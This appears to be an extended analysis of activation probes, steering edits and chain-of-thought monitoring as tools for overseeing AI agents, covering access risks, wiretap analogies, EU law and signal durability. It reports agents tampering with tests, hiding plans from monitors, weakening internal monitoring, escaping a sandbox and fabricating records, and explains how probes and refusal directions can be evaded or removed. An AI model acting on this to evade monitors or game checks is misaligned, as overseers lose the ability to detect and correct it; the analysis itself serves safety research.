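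A readout can also reveal things the user never wrote. A company could run the probes behind Chen and colleagues' dashboard without showing users the results, and sort its customers by the model's guesses about them. Some of those guesses would be wrong, which could harm people too.

The developer's main worry is that a competitor will copy its model by training another to imitate its outputs. A text log gives the competitor one token to match at each step, while activations from every layer of a model like gpt-oss-120b would give it about 104,000 numbers. That should make imitation easier, especially for a rival with a similar architecture, though how much easier is uncertain. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to refuse access to activations, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether a refusal is really about safety.

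### What an edit can do

An edit can weaken a safeguard, as Arditi and colleagues showed by removing the direction that governs refusals. It can also disable an agent, since a strong enough edit makes any model incoherent. It can steer an agent towards an aim that its user doesn't share, such as selling one company's products or favouring one political party.

Tilting is the hardest of these to notice. Chen and colleagues' edited chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, and a traveller who saw only that claim would have had no reason to doubt it. A subtler edit might only change which true things the agent mentions first. No single user could detect this, because the effect would appear only in averages over more conversations than one person has.

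A hidden system prompt can also do most of this, and in Wu and colleagues' tests prompts steered models better than edits did. But an edit leaves less evidence, which makes it attractive to someone with bad intentions. An employee can leak a prompt, an auditor can read it, and the model may repeat it. An activation edit adds no instruction to the event trace. An auditor who examines the released weights won't find it either, because it exists only on the server while the model runs. Auditors therefore have to test the model as customers receive it.

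This limits what a ban on control surfaces can achieve. A company that wants to bias its agents could still do so through prompts or training, and would lose only a discreet way of doing it.

### Five parties

The table sets out what each party could do with access to a running agent, and the safeguard that seems most useful against it.

| Party | What reading would permit | What editing would permit | Main safeguard |
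|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Monitor for misconduct; recover or profile customers' text | Correct faults; change any customer's agent without an instruction that shows | Record of edits kept outside the team that makes them; outside audit |
| Company that deploys the agent | Monitor its own agents; profile its customers | Adapt the agent; favour its own products or views | Signals from its own sessions only; a fixed list of approved edits; notice to users |
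| User | Check what the agent assumes about them; learn what sets off an alarm | Correct those assumptions; switch off refusals | Readings that reveal no alarm scores; harmless settings only |
| Intruder | Steal text; help copy the model; learn whom the provider is watching | Any of the edits above, in someone else's name | Isolated servers; separate logs; few accounts with access |
| The agent | Learn which plans set off an alarm | Lower its own readings; remove a cap; alter other agents | No route from the agent's tools to the control surface |

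The developer is the hardest party to restrain, because it holds the weights and can change them without a special interface. Internal rules can stop an employee from editing agents on their own initiative, but they can't stop the developer from making such edits its policy. Only an outside party can check that, and only if the developer chooses or is legally required to give it access.

A company that deploys an agent has good reasons to want edits. If its support agent asks customers needless questions, for example, it might want something like Zavattari and colleagues' gated steering. But it shouldn't need to send arbitrary vectors to the provider's server. The provider could test a set of edits, publish what each one does, and let customers choose among them. The provider would have to test every edit and repeat the tests for every new model, and customers with unusual needs would have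 to wait for a suitable edit or use prompts.

Showing users a model's internal readings can conflict with security. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study valued seeing what the model assumed about them. But an attacker who could see a misuse probe's live score would learn which wordings go undetected. Even without such feedback, rewording got many attacks past Kramár and colleagues' probe. A provider could therefore show users the readings that describe them and withhold those it uses for security. Some readings will belong to both groups, such as a measure of the model's suspicion about the user.

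An intruder could be an outsider with stolen credentials or an employee with valid ones. Isolation protects less against the employee, who needs access to do their job, so the provider has to rely on approvals and on records that the employee can't alter.

The agent belongs on this list because it runs commands with someone's permissions. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened monitoring during ordinary coding work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. If the control surface accepts commands from the machine where the coding agent works, or someone leaves the key to the control surface in a file there, the agent could use it too, whether or not it intended to escape oversight. Keeping the control surface on a separate machine that the agent can't reach would prevent this. That is harder at companies whose agents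 help with interpretability research, because those agents have to edit activations to do their job. They can work on copies of a model that serve no users and have no connection to the live servers.

### Two telephone networks

Security researchers have long argued that attackers will eventually use any access built for authorised overseers. The standard examples come from telephone wiretapping, where the law requires phone companies to be able to copy a suspect's calls.

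In January 2003 Vodafone Greece upgraded its switches, the computers that connect calls. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) explains that the upgrade from the manufacturer, Ericsson, included software that could copy a call to a second line. Ericsson also sold a management system in which staff enter each court-approved tap, so that an audit can compare the approved taps with the active ones. Vodafone hadn't bought that system, so it couldn't check who was using the software to tap phones.

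From August 2004, unknown intruders used the copying software to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. They altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in the switch's software while it was running. Ericsson had designed the switches to accept live changes because a restart would cut off calls. The altered code kept itself off the list of active programs, and the intruders could turn off the transaction log with a hidden signal.

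The taps were discovered only because the intruders made a mistake. In January 2005 one of their updates blocked some text messages, which triggered an automatic failure report. Ericsson's investigators then found the rogue code and the tapped numbers in copies that the switch regularly made of its memory. Vodafone removed the code at once, which almost certainly warned the intruders. The transaction logs went back only five days, and an upgrade later erased other access records. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote their account, nobody had established who was responsible.

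Spinellis reports on his blog that two other security researchers, Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, saw the case as evidence that wiretapping interfaces become inviting targets. Bellovin also stressed logging and procedure, and the details support his emphasis. An unused wiretapping function was dangerous because there was no independent record to check it against.

In the second case, US officials confirmed in 2024 that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American phone companies, but how it got in is less clear than many accounts suggest. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, wrote that the hack succeeded by exploiting the wiretapping systems that US law requires. An FBI official said in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) that the intruders did reach those systems but hadn't necessarily got in through them. At two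 of the companies, forensic analysis showed that they had first explored other parts of the network.

Two victims out of around 80 are too few to rule out other routes, and the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) noted that the methods were still not public. On this evidence, EPIC's claim about the cause goes too far. But the wiretapping systems did hold valuable information. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported in a joint statement that the intruders had copied information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. A foreign government could use such information to learn which of its agents the United States was watching.

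Several features of the Vodafone case carry over to language models. A provider could install editing software for research and leave it on its live servers, as Vodafone did with the wiretapping software. Inference servers also have to keep running, so their operators have similar reasons to allow live changes. Some of the people who want lists of wiretaps would also be interested in lists of the sessions that set off a weapons probe or the customers whose agents have been edited.

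The comparison with wiretaps fails in other respects, and most of these differences make the control surface less dangerous. The server has to compute the activations anyway, so an intruder who takes it over can read and change them even if the provider hasn't built an interface. An interface makes this more convenient, but it adds risk mainly when it gives access to people who don't control the server. A provider can also tell users that it monitors or edits an agent, whereas a wiretap has to stay secret from its target, so the victims of an illegal one are unlikely to notice it.

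Phone users can encrypt a conversation from end to end, which leaves the phone company with nothing useful to copy. According to EPIC, the FBI recommended this after Salt Typhoon. Users of a hosted model lack this option because the model ordinarily has to process their text in readable form. Editing a model's internal state is also worse than wiretapping in one respect, because it can change what the model says, whereas the prime minister's callers heard what he really said.

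The two cases support only the conclusion that intruders who get into a system will look for its oversight functions, and that misuse of those functions does the most damage when nobody keeps a separate record of their use.

### Access rules and their costs

Providers could restrict a control surface in several ways. Similar restrictions exist elsewhere in computing, but their drawbacks for activation edits are mostly untested, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work.

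The simplest rule is to allow reading without editing. The server passes a copy of the activations to a monitor, which returns scores but cannot change the agent's internal state. The overseer can't correct an agent during a run, but can still pause it. Researchers need to edit activations to check whether a readout is right, but they can do that on a separate copy of the model. A ban on editing doesn't protect privacy, so the monitor should discard activations once it has scored them.

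If a provider does allow live edits, it could set its servers to accept only signed ones. A signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. It would cover the vector, its strength, the layers and sessions it applies to, and its end date, so that nobody could alter these later. Keeping the full record takes little storage, since a vector for one layer of gpt-oss-120b takes up less than 6 kilobytes.

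An intruder who controls the server can skip the signature check, just as the intruders in Athens bypassed the normal procedure for wiretaps. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer that runs its own software, so that rogue code can't alter the logs. A provider could also rerun a sample of sessions on an isolated copy of the original weights. If the live server saved its token probabilities, they should match the copy's, apart from small rounding differences, unless someone had edited the model. Rerunning 1% of sessions would add roughly 1% to the computation. An intruder might also falsify the saved probabilities. Auditors would then have to look for statistical differences in the text, which could take many sessions.

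Requiring two people to approve each edit protects against a single dishonest employee or stolen account. Suppose ten people can approve edits and each account has a 1% chance of falling into the wrong hands in a given year. If one approval is enough, the chance that someone can misuse the system is

$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 9.6\%$$

If an edit needs two approvals, at least two accounts have to fail, and the chance drops to about 0.4%. This calculation assumes the failures are independent, but a break-in at the service that manages everyone's passwords would compromise both approvers' accounts at once.

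The main drawback of requiring two approvals is delay, so the rule should apply only to edits, and one person or an automatic system should be able to pause the agent without a second approval. The approvers can then decide whether an edit makes sense while the agent is paused. Another drawback is that overworked approvers may start to sign whatever a colleague sends them.

Expiry dates keep forgotten edits from accumulating. But an edit that expires during a task changes how the agent behaves for the rest of it, and if the edit was a protective cap, the protection ends without anyone deciding to end it. It would be safer to tie an edit to a task than to a date, and to pause the agent if the task outlasts the edit. Providers should likewise remove the editing software from live servers if they have no current use for it there.

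Notice to users is the only one of these rules that lets the affected people object. For most purposes, a notice such as "This assistant has been edited to ask fewer questions" would be enough. A provider investigating an attacker would want to delay the notice, and the rules could allow that for a limited time. People who see such notices constantly will stop reading them, as most of us have with cookie banners. Notifying the user also doesn't inform other people the agent affects, such as those who receive its emails.

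### Outside auditors

One argument for giving outsiders access is that customers can't inspect a hosted model themselves, and the developer has an interest in what an inspection finds. Outside reviewers have already found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. An auditor who sees only the company's own reports can't tell whether its probes miss half of all cases, or whether it has edited its agents to favour its own products.

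Giving outside auditors this access also creates risks. Each auditor is another organisation that an intruder can break into, usually with a smaller security budget than the developer. Auditors with raw activations would effectively hold customers' text, and might be able to help a competitor copy the model. If auditors could also edit live agents, it would be harder to tell who was responsible for an agent's mistake. An auditor that depends on the developer for access or payment may also be reluctant to criticise it.

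Auditing the model separately from its live traffic avoids much of this conflict. Auditors can safely have full access to an isolated copy, including the ability to edit it, as long as it processes only test data and stays on the developer's premises. They need far less access to live traffic. They could send the developer a probe to run on it and receive only totals and the log of edits.

Auditors would still have to trust the developer to run the probe honestly. They can test this by opening ordinary customer accounts, running sessions for which they know what the probe should find, and checking whether these appear in the totals. They would not directly see real misconduct in live traffic, so they would learn about a new kind of failure later than the developer does. That seems acceptable because it limits who can see customers' activations, though it might not be for a model that had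 already caused serious harm.

### Open-weight models

None of these rules binds someone who runs gpt-oss-120b on their own machines. They can read every activation, remove the refusal direction and leave no record. The developer can't require a signature or a second approval, or withdraw the model afterwards. Laws can forbid particular uses, and companies that host open models can set rules for their own servers, but nobody can restrict the edits people make on their own machines.

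Leaked activations are also a greater privacy risk when they come from an open model. SIPIT needs a copy of the model to turn activations back into text, and a copy of an open model is easier to get than a copy of a closed one.

Open weights still help protect against misuse by the developer. People who run a model themselves know what edits it has, because only they can add any. Outside researchers can also test the developer's claims, which is why many of the experiments on probes and steering used open models. A company that hosts an open model could serve an edited version under the original name, but a customer could rerun a few sessions on an unedited copy and compare the results.

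A developer deciding whether to release weights therefore has to assume that users can remove any safeguard that relies on activations. The remaining limits on dangerous abilities are what the model has learned and what people can do with its output.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a general legal rule on these questions, but it covers only some of them. Articles 12 and 14 apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit decisions, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They would apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not to one that fixes date parsers.

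Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system goes on sale. The law specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the match.

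The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to monitor its operation, interpret and override its output, and intervene or bring it to a halt in a safe state. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. This resembles two-person approval of changes to a system, but it covers a decision made with the system.

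The obligations don't apply yet. Stand-alone high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027. Articles 12 and 14 apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, from 2 August 2028.

Neither article mentions activations. A provider could apparently comply with an event trace and a stop button, as long as these are adequate for the system's risks. The closest reference is Article 14's phrase "the interpretation tools and methods available", which might come to include probes if they prove reliable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough because they lack a record of how people delegated work and exercised oversight. A log of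 who approved an edit, and why, would meet that need better than stored activations.

Runtime edits may also come under the Act as substantial modifications. The Act defines these as changes made after the system goes on sale that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. An unplanned edit that changed how an agent ranks job applicants could well qualify. A provider that intends to use edits would be wise to describe them in the original assessment, which would also give auditors a list to compare with the edits in use.

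### Limiting an agent's "agency"

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose using activations directly in regulation. They want to measure a system's agency separately from its intelligence, and to set limits on that agency. They initially define agency along three dimensions: preference rigidity (how consistently the system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking people), and goal persistence (how long it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles).

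Each dimension has a slider, modelled on Chen and colleagues' dashboard, that sets a target between −1 and 1. A probe reads the current value, and a controller adjusts the strength of a steering vector until the reading matches the target. A strength of 1 shifts the probe's logit by one standard deviation, measured on a set of calibration tasks. Regulators could then require tests at standard levels, set lower limits for sensitive uses, and forbid systems above a ceiling. Insurers could charge more for higher settings.

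The proposal contains no experiments, and Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that it needs validation. One dimension, independent operation, has some indirect support, since Zavattari and colleagues' edits made small agents ask fewer needless questions. But those edits increased independence, and a regulator would mostly want to reduce it.

The larger difficulty is measuring persistence. Chen and colleagues could check their probes against facts about the user, but there is no comparable fact about how persistent a model is. The controller guarantees only the probe's reading, as with Buurmeijer and colleagues' robots, so a company could meet a legal limit on that reading while its agent kept behaving as before.

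Boddy and Joseph expect the scale to be stable across models, which seems doubtful. Suppose, to simplify, that the probe tracks how many times an agent retries before it gives up. If one model's retries vary by about 2 and another's by about 20, one unit on the slider is about 2 retries for the first model and about 20 for the second. One of their comparisons is to limits on nuclear material, where a regulator can rely on a kilogram being the same everywhere. Yoo and colleagues found that even one model's ordinary reading on the Assistant Axis shifted between languages.

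A ceiling also assumes that less agency is safer. That is often true, but Boddy and Joseph themselves suggest that agents in critical infrastructure should have high persistence for reliability. Their limits would therefore have to differ by dimension and by use, which makes a single maximum level hard to apply.

The sliders would create the same risk as any other way of editing a model, because anyone who can turn an agent's persistence down can also turn it up. If the weights are open, anyone can do this. Regulators who want to limit agents' independence and persistence soon would do better to cap the number of steps an agent may take, the time it may run and the permissions it has. The harness can enforce those limits, and an inspector can check them in the event trace without interpreting any activations.

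## Whether the signals last as models are trained and become aware of them

A cap on an agent's steps will work just as well on next year's model. A probe may not, because someone trained it on one model's activations at one time. A readout that passed its tests can fail later for at least three reasons: developers update the model and leave the readout alone, training rewards the model for whatever keeps the monitor quiet, or the model works out that someone is watching or editing it. (The inputs can also change while the model stays the same, as with the long prompts in Google's study.)

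### How a good signal stops working

Suppose a tampering probe reads only the first number of a two-number activation and raises an alarm above 2. In the current model, tampering steps produce (4, 1) and honest ones produce (1, 1). The developers then train the model to write better Python, and afterwards tampering steps produce (1.5, 4). The model tampers as often as before and isn't hiding anything, but the probe misses every case. Switching to a model with longer activations would at least cause an error message. After a small update, the probe still runs and returns plausible scores, so the overseer may not notice the problem.

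Training against a monitor has a different effect. Suppose the coding agent earns 1 point in training if the tests pass and loses 2 points if the monitor flags it. Honest repairs succeed 30% of the time and are never flagged, while tampering always makes the tests pass. The monitor catches 90% of tampering when the agent writes out its plan and 10% when it doesn't.

| What the agent does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
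|---|---|---|
| Repairs the code honestly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tampers and writes out the plan | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Tampers and writes nothing about it | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The agent gains nothing by keeping quiet until the penalty is added, which makes quiet tampering its best option. The penalty would favour honest repairs only if the monitor caught more than 35% of the quiet cases ($1-2d<0.3$, where $d$ is the detection rate). So a penalty can work, but only if the monitor is good at catching the best-hidden version of the behaviour, which is the version developers have the least data on.

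An agent can defeat a monitor without further training if it comes across information about the monitor. While fixing `test_parse_date`, for example, it might open a configuration file describing a program that reads its reasoning. It could then delete the test without writing any reasoning first. The same weights would have produced a readable plan if the agent hadn't opened the file, so a monitor that did well in tests without such a file could still fail when the agent finds one.

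### What happened to chain of thought

Developers have used chain-of-thought monitors for longer than probes, so they have more experience of how these monitors fail. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that plainly stated their intentions, with phrases such as "Let's hack", before subverting a task. A second model could read this text and flag the misbehaviour. When the researchers penalised such thoughts in training, most of the misbehaviour continued, and the model hid its intent. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought. A company that wanted to show users presentable reasoning could have a separate model summarise the original.

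In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published a joint position paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, among others. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the researchers called this monitoring a valuable addition to other safety measures but warned that it might be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

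The paper also distinguished between two reasons a model may reason in text: it can't do the task otherwise, or it merely tends to. This distinction helps explain later results. An overseer can count on seeing the reasoning only when the model needs to write it out, and the researchers didn't know how much of the monitoring success so far depended on that need.

At first, models seemed to have little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. A study in March 2026 asked 13 models to solve problems while following instructions about their reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words. According to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, the models followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases.

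GPT-6 Astra, released six months later, can do much more. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, using figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes tests by AISI.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning text (OpenAI, texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning text (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
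| Length of maths problem it solves half the time with no reasoning text (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a chain-of-thought monitor catches when the model has instructions to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

OpenAI compared texts of similar length because longer reasoning is harder to control. In one example, Astra solved a physics problem in alternating upper- and lower-case letters. In another, Astra was told to think about anything except the question, which was about a historical official. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

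The maths result is the most worrying for monitoring, because it suggests that Astra needs written reasoning for far fewer tasks. AISI cautions that the figure may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data.

Astra is also harder to monitor when nobody asks it to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of this decline to shorter reasoning texts, some of them empty. The gap between the two models mostly closes when the texts are longer, but it remains in some tests, including one in which researchers added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the reasoning text contained what looked like an independent justification.

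Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because in one test Astra hid confidential figures more clumsily, in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used acrostics and image captions.

### What changes when the model knows about the monitor

OpenAI also tested the effect of telling Astra about a monitor. The researchers instructed Astra to attack a server they had planted as a trap, because it rarely did so without being told to. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When the researchers told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to avoid the monitor, the detection rate fell substantially. Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings had no reasoning text. A monitor that could also read the actions still caught every successful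 attack.

The same kind of notice made no clear difference when the researchers asked Astra to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge. Detection collapsed only when they told Astra to hide what it was doing. So awareness of a monitor doesn't always lead to evasion, and it's unclear why it did in one test and not the other.

Astra apparently can't hide reasoning that it needs. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve hard maths problems during programming work, using problems that each took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. It solved some of them, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. OpenAI concludes that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without a chain of thought. However, an agent can use its reasoning text for the innocent parts of a harmful task, such as working out how a program is organised, without mentioning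 the task's purpose.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other tests. This is a fair point about how likely Astra is to evade a monitor in normal use, but those other tests are easier to fool if a model can control what it reveals. In a coding test, Astra became less monitorable when asked to, but it didn't become more monitorable when asked to do that.

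### The causes of the decline

Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning to an extent not seen in earlier models, and OpenAI is still looking for the cause. The company's 2025 experiment would suggest that someone had penalised Astra's reasoning, but OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of it.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models which predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and that some changes to a model's architecture improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues acknowledge that these two abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect larger and more intelligent models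 to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

If they are right, developers could avoid every known mistake and still lose much of the signal, because some causes of that loss also make models more useful.

### Leaving the reward unchanged

OpenAI still tries to avoid training models to hide, so it leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample sets off its monitors. According to Diario TI, it also keeps the sample in training, and the monitors run alongside training without delaying it.

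Penalizing a flagged sample is risky, and removing it can have a similar effect. Suppose the agent tampers 100 times, writing out its plan in 80 cases and nothing in the other 20, and the monitor flags only the 80. If the developers removed those, every example of successful tampering left in the data would be one without a written plan. Keeping all 100 avoids training the model to favor tampering without writing out its plan.

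The drawback is that the model gets its full reward all 100 times it cheats, including the 80 times the developers' monitor detects it, so training will probably make tampering more common. The developers accept more misconduct in exchange for being able to detect it, which makes sense only if they act on what they find.

They can often do so by fixing the task. If the harness restored the original test file before grading, tampering would earn no reward whether or not the agent wrote about it, and honestly repairing the code would earn the most reward. The monitor would have helped the developers find the loophole without being part of the reward. This doesn't work as well for research tasks in which an agent makes less effort than it could, because there may be no independent way to measure what it could have done.

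Developers' decisions can bring back some of the pressure to evade the monitor. If they train eight versions of a model and release the one with the fewest alarms, they may be choosing the version that best evades it. This pressure is much weaker than a penalty on every sample, because a choice among eight versions conveys at most three bits of information about the monitor, while checking a million samples for alarms could convey up to a million bits. But the pressure would add up if developers made such choices for every new model.

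### Whether activations are sturdier

The main reason to expect more from activations than from text is that a model has to compute its answers and decisions in its activations, even when it doesn't write about them. When Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and then answered the history question correctly, its text contained no work on the question, so the answer must have come from its activations. An agent that decides to delete a test without writing about it must also compute that decision in its activations.

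A model also seems to have less control over its activations than over its text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked Claude models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. The word's representation was stronger when he told them to think about it than when he told them not to, so they had some control. But it stayed above its usual level even when he told them not to. This was a simple test with single words, and it doesn't rule out that a model could learn to suppress a plan.

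The argument against is that the computation need not stay in the form the probe learned. Suppose a later part of the model reads an activation $h$ through a matrix $W$. Training could rotate the activation by a matrix $R$ and adjust $W$ to compensate:

$$h'=Rh,\qquad W'=WR^{-1},\qquad W'h'=WR^{-1}Rh=Wh$$

The later part receives the same result, so this change wouldn't affect the model's behaviour. But a quarter turn would move the activation (4, 1) to (−1, 4), and a probe that reads the first number would get −1 instead of 4. Real training is unlikely to produce such a neat rotation. The example shows only that an overseer can't infer from unchanged behaviour that a probe still works.

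Small changes might be enough to make a probe less reliable. When Cooney and colleagues tested a deception probe on models trained to lie, it still usually scored lies above honest answers, but its threshold no longer separated the two well. The kind of lie had changed as well as the model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem was due to the training.

Retraining the probe after each model update would deal with ordinary drift if the overseer has reliable examples from the new model. A bigger problem is that training can, deliberately or accidentally, make a model's probes miss what they should catch. Anthropic's and Google's studies provide little evidence about this because, as *AI safety at the frontier* points out, neither addressed evasion that a model might learn through reinforcement learning.

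It therefore seems wise to keep probe scores out of the reward, as with the chain of thought. OpenAI doesn't use the probes in its frontier reinforcement learning runs, so their scores can't influence those runs. But the company also gives up a possible source of warnings during training, when some of the worst incidents have occurred.

Probes also depend on the chain of thought, because researchers often need the reasoning text to decide which examples to label as deception, as Cooney and colleagues did. As models write out less of their reasoning, overseers will have more reason to want probes but fewer trustworthy examples to train and check them on.

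Activations are probably harder for a model to disguise than text during a single run. They are no more reliable than text after a model is updated, and may be less so, because a person can still read the new model's reasoning but needs a new probe to read its activations. Evidence from large models is most limited on how reliable activations remain when training puts pressure on them.

### Models that notice an edit

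A model may also notice when someone edits its activations. Lindsey tested this by adding directions for particular concepts, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations. He told the model that he might insert a thought and asked whether it detected one. When he added the capital-letters direction, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an inserted thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything from which it could have guessed the concept.

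Opus 4.1 was among the best models tested, but it succeeded only about 20% of the time, even at the layer and strength that worked best. Weaker edits often went unnoticed, and stronger ones could make the model incoherent.

That rate doesn't apply directly to an agent at work. Nobody would normally tell the coding agent to look for inserted thoughts, which should make it less likely to report one. But an edit during a long task could stay in place for thousands of tokens, giving the agent many chances to notice it. Opus 4.1 dates from August 2025, and more capable models generally did better in Lindsey's tests, so newer models may detect more edits. A model could also react to an edit without mentioning it.

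An evaluation's result could be spoiled if the model notices that its internal state is being edited. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had noticed Anthropic suppressing its suspicion of being tested, it would have had a strong new reason to think it was in a test. Noticing the edit in even 20 of 100 scenarios could matter, because the model misbehaved in only 8 or 9. There is no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 did notice, but evaluators can't assume that a model is unaware of an edit because it doesn't comment on it.

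Many corrective edits don't need to be secret. For example, if an overseer reduces an agent's habit of asking needless questions, it hardly matters whether the agent knows. An edit meant to stop deliberate sabotage is riskier to rely on, because an agent that noticed it might try to work around it. Pausing the agent doesn't require secrecy.

An agent could use the same ability to report that an intruder had tampered with it, but it would miss at least four edits out of five and might even defend the change. In another of Lindsey's experiments, he put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word and to invent a reason for it. An edited coding agent might likewise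 give a sincere but false explanation for deleting a test, so an overseer who suspects tampering would do better to rerun the session on an unedited copy than to ask the agent.

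## The evidence needed before oversight relies on these tools

A probe that may have stopped working after the last model update can still be worth running, as long as nobody has given up another safeguard because of it. But an overseer takes a risk by letting the coding agent delete files without approval because the probe is supposed to flag bad deletions.

### What counts as reliance

An overseer relies on a tool when they make a decision that would be wrong if the tool failed. For example, they rely on a probe if they leave an agent running unattended overnight because the probe is switched on. If a person still approves every risky command, the overseer isn't relying on the probe, and much weaker evidence is enough to justify running it.

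Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful deletions in a year, and the people who approve commands stop 70 of them. The overseer also has a probe that caught 90% of harmful deletions in tests. The table shows how many deletions get through if the probe still catches 90% in use, and if it catches only 40%. The table assumes that the people and the probe make unrelated mistakes.

| Arrangement | Probe catches 90% | Probe catches 40% |
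|---|---|---|
| People only | 30 | 30 |
| People and probe | 3 | 18 |
| Probe only | 10 | 60 |

Even the poor probe can prevent some harm if it is added as an extra alarm. At worst, it flags only deletions that people would have stopped anyway, and the total stays at 30. Replacing people with the probe doubles the harm. An overseer who wants to add the probe therefore only has to know that it flags some real cases without raising too many false alarms. Before replacing people with it, the overseer has to know that it catches more than 70% of real cases in use, which is far harder to establish.

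People can also come to rely on a probe without deciding to. If they see no alarms for weeks, they will probably read fewer logs. A simple check is to ask what anyone would have done differently last month if the probe had returned zero for every step. If they would have done nothing differently, the probe is still an extra alarm. In a cascade, something would always have changed, because a low score keeps a step from reaching the later stages. OpenAI therefore relies on its probes wherever their scores determine what its reviewer reads, although the random 5% sample of unflagged activity reduces that dependence a little.

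### Real cases to test on

To measure a detection rate, the overseer needs cases that they know to be real, and quite a lot of them. Suppose a probe flags all of $n$ independent real cases. The overseer can then conclude with 95% confidence that its detection rate is above $r$ if

$$r^n<0.05$$

A rate above 90% takes 29 cases without a miss, and a rate above 99% takes 299. Twenty-nine steps from the same break-in don't qualify, because they are closer to one case than to 29. (Harmless steps are plentiful, so the false positive rate is much easier to measure.)

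Few developers are likely to have 29 separate incidents of the same kind. According to Diario TI, OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. The recorded incidents are the most realistic, but they include only those that somebody noticed, in some cases because an earlier monitor flagged them. A new probe could detect them all and still miss the kinds of incident that the earlier monitor missed.

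Simulated attacks can be more varied than tests that use a model told to lie. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that one of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of agents. The exercise produced records of agent runs containing covert attacks, which can serve as test cases. A person trying to beat a monitor will probably come up with harder cases than a model told to lie, but those cases still reflect a person's ideas about how an agent might misbehave.

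Researchers also get positive cases by training a model to misbehave, and it's unclear how closely its activations resemble those of a model that misbehaves without such training. There is reason to expect some resemblance, since both models learned about lying and cheating from the same kind of text. But training on one narrow bad habit may produce an unusually clear signal. A model without that training may have misread an instruction or found an excuse, as the agent that disabled security alerts seems to have done.

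The evidence on a related question isn't encouraging. When Cooney and colleagues switched from models told to lie to models trained to lie, the performance of one probe design fell almost to chance. It could fall again on lies that arise naturally.

OpenAI's audits offer a partial test of whether a probe would detect misbehavior that nobody provoked. OpenAI says its auditor agents keep changing a model's tasks and surroundings until it misbehaves. One model tried to get past its sandbox to recover lost data, and in another case a model made up replacement records without telling the user. An overseer could run a probe first on instructed misbehavior, then on trained misbehavior, then on misbehavior elicited by audits. If the detection rate falls at each step, the overseer should expect it to be lower still for unprovoked cases.

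### Unfamiliar conditions

Testing a probe on held-back examples from its training collection shows only that it works on that collection. A better test uses whole categories left out of training, such as one programming language, all tasks over 200 steps, or everything from the latest month. Kramár and colleagues held out long prompts, and their averaged probe failed on them, which shows why this kind of test is necessary.

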